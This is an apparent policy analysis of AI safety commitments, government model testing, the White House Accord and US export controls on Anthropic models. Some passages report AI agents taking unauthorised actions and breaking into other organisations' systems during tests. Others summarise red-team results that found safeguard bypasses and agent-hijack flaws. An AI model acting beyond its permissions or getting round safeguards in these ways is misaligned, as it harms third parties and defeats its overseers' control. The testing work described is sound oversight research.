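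| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Concern about biotechnology | Concern about cybersecurity | No one |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Each company sets its own limits for severe risks | The same | No one |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies and the US president | Monitor biosecurity and chemical threats | Monitor cybersecurity and prevent unintended hacking | An auditor that the company hires |

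### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised President Biden that they would have their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangerous capabilities. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks and publish reports on what their models could do. These promises covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models then on the market. The companies did not say what they would do if a model failed a test, so a developer could find that its model helped with a weapon, report the finding and still release the model without breaking these promises.

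The G7 governments used very similar wording in their Hiroshima code of conduct, but added nuclear weapons and mentioned that AI could help non-state actors. The code is voluntary. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about the code, but does not verify them.

Two days after the G7 published its code, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, but none promised to pass a law.

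The Seoul commitments went furthest. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies' text does not name particular weapons, but the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU named AI help with chemical or biological weapons as an example of a severe risk. China did not join the ministers' statement. In Paris the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the final declaration, which dealt less with weapons.

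### How researchers scored the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public information to score all 16 companies on a detailed scheme based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

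A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protections they were looking for. The company may still guard its weights, since it has good reasons not to reveal its defences to potential thieves. Scores can also overstate compliance, because a company can earn points by describing a practice that its staff rarely follow. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each promise in a form that outsiders can verify.

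*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the plans that 12 companies had published after Seoul. It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents kill people, and the plans scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most plans set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify which capabilities would make the company pause development, although the Seoul promise not to develop a model if it is too dangerous depends on defining such a point.

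The scores are low, but the standard was demanding. The companies never promised in Seoul to meet the standards of the nuclear or aviation industries. The study also graded documents rather than behaviour, so a company with a thin plan might still test its models carefully.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on a wider range of safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five developers a D or D-. The grades depend heavily on the experts' judgement. A more concrete finding, from that summer's edition, was that only three of seven developers had reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

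The timing of a safety document can matter as much as its content. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Google regarded the early version as experimental, but sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The commitments don't define when a model counts as deployed, so neither side could take the dispute to anyone with the authority to settle it.

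### Anthropic's dropped pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in 2023, with version 3.0. The old policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic had written that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its models advanced faster than it could add the required protections. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a binary trigger, because a model that reached a threshold had to wait until the company was certain it would be safe.

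The new policy has no such trigger. Instead, Anthropic promises to put safeguards in place, publish its safety evaluations and issue regular roadmaps and risk reports. It also separates what it will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It has not ruled out pausing, but City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that pauses no longer apply if the company believes it is not ahead of its competitors.

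The change matters most when a dangerous model is ready before its safeguards are. If tests showed that a new model gave serious help with a pathogen, the old policy required Anthropic to stop until it had adequate protections. The new policy allows it to consider what its rivals have already released and to continue if it is not in the lead.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. If one developer paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed governments, which it thought had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had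 argued for the change, thought the whole strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and preferred to set ambitious goals.

The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this makes it harder for developers to trust each other and for governments to trust any of them. He describes some outsiders who went further and concluded that no AI lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race. Quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he argues that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

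Anthropic's argument about competition has some force, because a pause by one company does little to protect the public if another sells an equally dangerous model the next week. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and could have written then that it would pause only while it was ahead. That promise would have been much less impressive, and people deciding whether to work for Anthropic or buy from it could have taken that into account.

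The old policy had effects while it lasted. Zvi acknowledges that Anthropic successfully introduced the safeguards of its third safety level, which it designed mainly to guard against theft of the model weights and misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar frameworks, and California and New York later put the idea into law. Anthropic also kept its chemical and biological protections on new models after it dropped the pledge in February.

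Dropping the pledge had no legal consequence. Laws against deception were of little use because Anthropic announced the new policy instead of quietly ignoring the old one. California's law already required large developers to follow their published plans, but it let them change those plans if they published the new version and their reasons. The European Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers. Anthropic lost trust, but its business does not seem to have suffered much. Investors valued the company at about $380 billion at the time, and in November its value reached $2 trillion on its first day on the stock market.

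Anthropic has met at least one of the goals it set in place of the pledge. In February it promised to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' attacks on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The work is useful against a specific danger, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and it can change its other goals if they prove too hard.

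### Training runs and releases that companies held back

Anthropic paused some AI training within months of giving up its promise to pause. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test. OpenAI had already paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

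Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards for the tests. In one case, a misconfigured test environment run by another company gave the model internet access. Anthropic moved teams to other work and required each to meet certain security criteria before returning. Both companies slowed or paused some of their work, but Axios notes that "neither is stopping".

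Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. He admitted that holding models back had caused "costly delays".

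Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build and improve their successors without people. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the period could grow over time. Two weeks is a short time to examine a model, but it gives testers a chance to find faults before the model helps design the next one.

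These decisions probably cost a lot of money, and the later ones came within two weeks of the stock market debut, when new shareholders were watching. They count against the view that companies never put safety before profit. They are weaker evidence that companies keep promises, because Anthropic had not promised any of these delays in advance. It chose them at its own discretion and can end them the same way. The summer pauses also came only after models had broken into other organisations' systems.

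Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators is a better example of a kept promise. These are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to using them without waiting for rivals to do the same or for a law to require it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has since begun working with them.

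He also explains why he expects one company's promises to influence others. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". This is plausible because companies compete for scarce engineers, and it fits the spread of safety frameworks. But the events of February suggest that the effect is limited for a promise to stop and let competitors overtake, because a company has much more to lose from that than from a practice that helps it recruit.

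### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has since resigned. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 and 2024 promises, did not sign.

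Each company committed itself to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
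3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) gives the wording of the first layer. It doesn't mention nuclear or radiological weapons, though the word "like" could include them. The Accord also sets no threshold for any weapon and doesn't commit companies to withhold a dangerous model, so it is weaker than the Seoul commitments on those points. It is stronger on outside checks, because the companies agreed in writing to let an outsider examine their controls.

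The audit's usefulness will depend on details that the Accord leaves open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the Accord does not require the company to publish the findings or send them to the government.

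President Trump called the Accord morally binding and described the approach as "self-policing". In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts this approach with his June order, under which government agencies would examine models before release. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. As Arnold & Porter point out, they also wrote that every company training and deploying frontier models should adopt the layers, which could affect what courts and customers expect from companies that never signed.

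For two months the Accord had no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
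| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

The dates show whether a company is late. However, their order is odd, because a company should hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards the auditor would presumably use. A company could also meet every deadline by appointing a small team, signing a contract and holding one meeting.

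Under the Accord, large developers could have outside auditors a year before Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028. But Illinois will also make developers publish the auditor's report and can penalise a company that skips the audit. The Accord has no penalty, although a company that falsely claimed in public to have an auditor could face a deception case.

Amodei welcomed the Accord but wants Congress to go beyond it. His proposed law would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also limit the pace of recursive self-improvement and of frontier development generally. Scripps News reports that he wants the testing to be mandatory and the risk assessments to cover models that companies use only internally. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument in February, since a company that fears losing ground by pausing alone has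 good reason to want a rule that also binds its rivals. Such a law would also suit a company that already does much of what it requires, so legislators should examine the details carefully.

### Promises between the United States and China

Governments face the same problem as the companies. Neither the United States nor China wants to slow down while the other continues, so their recent promises concern communication more than restraint. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to begin a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* attributes these terms to the Chinese foreign ministry. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the American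 account was similar but called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November.

The channel could be most useful after a cyber attack. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A direct line would let officials explain quickly, though the other side might not believe them.

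The agreement would also have to make clear when to call. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked who would answer at each end and whether the agreement defines an incident, which might be a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A narrow definition could leave out a biological case, such as a developer discovering that a foreign group had used its model to work on a pathogen.

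Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed somewhat wider aims. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

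After the meeting, Bessent described a further understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This covers how the two armed forces use AI, and does not oblige either country to stop its companies from selling a model that helps private groups make weapons.

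Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week. But on 20 November, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), there were no details about what these would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

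An incident channel can work without enforcement because both governments want to avoid an accidental conflict. Joint guardrails would be harder if they required each country to hold back profitable or militarily useful models. Each government would then have a reason to cheat and would want to inspect the other's laboratories. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

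## Government testing by agreement in the United Kingdom and the United States

Britain and the United States examine some of the most powerful AI models before release, with the developers' permission. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do most of this work. Neither has a legal right to demand a model. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a second American route, through which security agencies can examine models that are unusually good at hacking.

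### How a test by agreement works

The company decides how much access to give. Testers with only a paying customer's access can see how the finished product behaves, but its filters hide what the underlying model could do. Better access includes a version that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI says it gave AISI such versions in 2025, along with its internal rules on forbidden content and prototypes of its biological safeguards. The testers could also have some protections switched off, which helped them identify which layer had blocked a request.

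In biology and chemistry, testers measure uplift by asking the model questions about planning and troubleshooting, letting it use scientific software and sometimes watching novices attempt laboratory work with its help. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They gave it programs for analysing genetic sequences, because a model that uses them well can do more than its written answers suggest. Biological results are slow to produce and easy to dispute because someone has to judge whether a real person could have used the help.

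Cyber tests measure the dangerous ability more directly. Testers let the model attack computer systems they have built, starting with single flaws and moving on to simulated company networks where an attack takes many steps, and record how far it gets. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can carry out such an attack, though a real network may also have defenders who notice the attack.

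Testers also try to make the public version give help that it should refuse. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that this was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get forbidden biological help from one model, and more than seven hours to get it from another released six months later.

The company normally sees the findings first, and security officials may see them too. The public gets a summary or nothing, partly because a detailed account of a weakness in a biological filter would help people exploit it.

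If testers find a problem, they tell the company, which decides what to do and often fixes it. OpenAI says that in 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who exploited them could take over the session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI's reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards also led to changes.

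OpenAI wanted to fix these faults and could do so cheaply. If testers found that a model helped too much with a virus and that no filter reliably prevented this, they would be asking the company to hold back a product that might be worth billions. The testers could only argue, brief ministers or, if their agreement allowed it, go public.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. It grew out of a taskforce ministers had set up earlier that year. AISI is a team inside government and has no statute of its own. At the summit, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

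In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime, and not to work on freedom of speech. The institute had tested whether AI models could help with weapons and hacking from the start, so the change mostly narrowed its other work.

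AISI has since become one of the better-staffed bodies of its kind. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October that it had more than 100 technical specialists (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Later that month the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It also set aside £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab could help even if a developer had not tested its model properly.

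Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. British ministers spent several weeks working on the problem with the developers and the US government, including at a gathering of AI companies at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing Argon and other new models. He said AISI had retained access, whereas Infosecurity Magazine reports that testing had resumed.

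AISI therefore needs the company's permission to test an American model and, in practice, the US government's as well. A British law could replace only the company's permission.

### British plans for a frontier AI bill

The Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July but did not announce a bill. In November Kyle said that the law would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an independent public body. The government then put the bill off.

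On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator to deal with severe risks to human rights. AI-enabled weapons fit that argument because Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life as well as to refrain from killing, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must regulate dangerous industrial activities. A government that knew of the danger and relied on companies' goodwill might have to defend that choice in court. However, the Convention gives governments wide discretion over their methods, so it probably doesn't oblige Britain to pass a frontier AI law.

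*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain a model. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". It also cites the head of the security service MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons.

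Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports evidence that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could then order independent checks, pause risky training, delay or forbid a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and AISI would supply the evidence. Engineers may speak more freely to AISI's scientists if those scientists can't fine their employer, though this benefit would shrink if AISI had to pass everything it learned to the regulator.

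So far the government has preferred to add smaller powers to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services such as energy, health and water. In September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). After Narayan set out his plans in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that they contained "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes her and also quotes Narayan telling developers not to release a system if they can't adequately control its risks, though he had no legal means of stopping them at that point.

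A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the details would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry. Commentators disagree about how far the amendment reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions if they refuse. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relies on its model.

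In *Cyber security*, Miller describes a much smaller power, to gather information after an incident in which someone has lost oversight or control of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Even on Smith's reading, the bill exists to protect computer systems, so it would be an awkward basis for demanding a test of whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

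Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, proposed a more direct solution in amendments on statutory powers for AISI. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes the amendments and reports that the government was resisting a separate proposal for a single cyber regulator.

The bill had still not passed at the beginning of December 2026. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that people must always keep control of AI systems. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027, and AISI is to publish proposed international standards before then. His plans did not include a frontier AI bill. British law still doesn't require a developer to give AISI a model,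 tell it about a dangerous finding or wait for its opinion.

### CAISI and the AI Action Plan

The American institute has a similar history. President Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency. The institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and told it to focus on demonstrable dangers, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI kept working with both companies.

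The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then gave CAISI a central part in testing for national security risks. The plan recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models together with their developers and with agencies that understand cyber attacks and CBRN weapons. It also called for CAISI and the security agencies to keep their tests up to date and assess models from rival countries. These instructions and recommendations were addressed to the government and did not oblige any developer to supply a model.

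CAISI can test a model with published weights without the developer's agreement. In 2025 it tested several downloadable models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The developer cannot refuse such tests, but they start only after the model is public.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The order of 2 June 2026 moved the most sensitive cyber testing towards the security agencies. Section 3, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the arrangements. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but NIST did not lead the work.

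Section 3(a) orders the classified benchmark, a fixed set of tests that lets officials compare models. The NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others before setting the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only cyber capability, not CBRN risk. The section does not require anyone to test a covered model's biological capabilities, though CAISI could still do so under its own agreements.

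Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. The developer can give the government access, on terms that protect its secrets, for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30-day period is a maximum, and it ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer finishes a model on 1 March and offers it to the government the same day, trusted partners such as hospitals and banks could have it by 31 March, and the public might wait until May. But the order sets no minimum gap between release to trusted partners and release to the public, so the company could also release the model to everyone on 1 April.

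Partners get access first because a model that finds software flaws can also help repair them. Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get access where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse that checks reported flaws and coordinates the patches. Anthropic had already given its Mythos model to selected partners in April so that they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Early access is less useful against a biological weapon, because nobody can protect a whole population from a new virus in a few weeks.

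Joint selection also has a drawback, because early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable and the order gives only general aims for choosing who receives it. A bank that was not chosen would have no clear standard to cite in a complaint.

Section 3(c) provides that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing. Officials keep their powers under other laws, including the export controls that the government used against Anthropic later that month. Under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer that wanted a guarantee of confidentiality would have to get it from a contract or another law.

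An earlier draft of the order set a 90-day review, which the final version cut to 30 days. In Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), lawyers from the American firm Cravath explain that the president nearly issued the order in May, but the White House withdrew it over fears that it would slow American companies down. Thirty days is enough for many automated cyber tests, but not for the laboratory trial with 153 novices, which took eight weeks.

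### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, and a White House official confirmed this to CBS News without describing the framework's contents. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

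The reasons for keeping the test questions secret hardly apply to the terms of the deal. Attackers would gain very little from knowing how long the government keeps a model, which agencies see the results and what they do after a worrying one. Unless the terms are published, Congress can't easily judge whether the scheme works, and a smaller developer can't compare its treatment with that of the three companies that saw the draft. The Cravath lawyers also raise the concern that decisions may rest with a small number of officials, several of whom have since left.

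### The case for agreement

Agreements let governments start testing quickly. The British institute was testing models within months of its creation, while the European Commission had to wait until August 2026 to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Testers can also replace an outdated test without asking a legislature, which matters because some biological question sets became too easy for models within a year or two.

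Testers who work by agreement may also learn more than a regulator would. OpenAI showed AISI unfinished safeguards partly because AISI could help improve them and could not punish the company for their faults. A developer facing a regulator has reason to have its lawyers check every answer first. A law could preserve some of this openness by requiring access but keeping the testers separate from the people who impose fines, as the Commons committee proposes.

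The best argument for testing by agreement is that a contract lets governments and companies share secrets that the other needs, under rules both accept. Governments know things about weapons that companies may not lawfully know, so only officials can check whether a model has reconstructed part of a classified warhead design. Companies have secrets that they would rather not put in a public filing. However, a statute could protect the same secrets, so sharing them safely does not require giving companies the right to refuse testing.

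### Refusal, late access and findings without force

Companies can refuse to take part, and those that agree are probably the more careful ones. But the Cravath lawyers think that taking part could reduce the risk of later disruption by the government, although they add that it is no guarantee. A developer that has seen officials cut off a competitor's model may not feel entirely free to decline. This pressure makes the scheme more effective but also less voluntary.

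Late access is harder to notice because a developer can cooperate fully and still deliver the model after it has scheduled the launch and promised the product to customers. The testers may then have enough time to find a problem but not to check whether the fix works. The Congressional Research Service adds that the American review may be too short even to find the danger. Companies can also change a model after the test, and neither the order nor the British arrangements create a statutory duty to submit the new version.

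The Congressional Research Service warns that government systems holding large amounts of sensitive information about models and software flaws could attract attackers. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

The most serious gap is that the government testers have no power to act. If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous and its developer disagrees, the developer decides what happens unless ministers can find another law to use. The White House Accord, which the companies signed in September, does not change this in the United States, because the auditor reports to the company's own board. American officials can use export controls in an emergency, but the British government has no equivalent for a model built in California.

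Opponents of a British testing law worry that companies would release their models later in Britain or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Late or withheld releases do harm, particularly when defenders need the newest models to find flaws in their own systems. But Britain had no frontier AI law when its releases were delayed or withheld, so the figures don't measure how much difference a duty to allow testing would make. Developers that already give AISI early access would have little extra work. The duty would mainly affect companies that refuse access, and if one of them was American, AISI might still have to wait for the US government's permission.

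## The power to stop a model: American export controls and the bills in Congress

Government testers in Britain and the United States can only advise developers, but the US Commerce Department controls exports, and companies that defy it risk prosecution. In June 2026 the department used export law to force Anthropic to take its two most advanced models off the market. Congress had never passed a law for stopping an AI model, but its members have since proposed several.

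### The order to Anthropic

The two models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity work and released to the public. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyber attacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

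On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named item and can take effect without public consultation. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could send either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person counts as a "deemed export" even inside the United States, so Anthropic also needed a licence to give access to its own engineers who were foreign persons.

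Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. Anthropic could not quickly work out which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic called the order disproportionate. It described the weakness as narrow and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said the problem affected models that had been on the market for months. The facts remain disputed. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), a security researcher who saw the underlying work considered it defensive research, not a bypass of the safeguards. A single-source report attributed the order partly to fears that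 a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says officials never raised this.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. It covered the organisations listed in an annex and the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so some of the people best placed to use the model for defence had been without it for two weeks. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

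Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks in the models;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models;
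- tell the government about any malicious activity.

No statute requires Anthropic to keep these promises, but it probably has more reason to keep them than most promises, because Commerce could respond to a breach by sending another letter.

The shutdown was much wider than the order required. Lutnick had restricted only foreign persons, but American users also lost access because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could have obeyed the same order and kept selling to Americans, including any who wanted to attack a hospital's computers. Export law can therefore stop a model completely only when the developer can't tell foreign users from American ones.

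### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were under restriction. OpenAI showed the government what its new models could do and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of vetted partners. It shared the partners' names with officials. The company called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

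OpenAI did not announce any licence requirement of its own. In principle it could have refused, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's products. Sam Altman, its chief executive, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

An official who controls the list of early customers could use it to reward friends. But the government had a reason to want a short list, because a weakness in the safeguards does less damage when a few known organisations have access than when millions of people do.

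### The legal basis and the doubts about it

Lutnick relied on two powers. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

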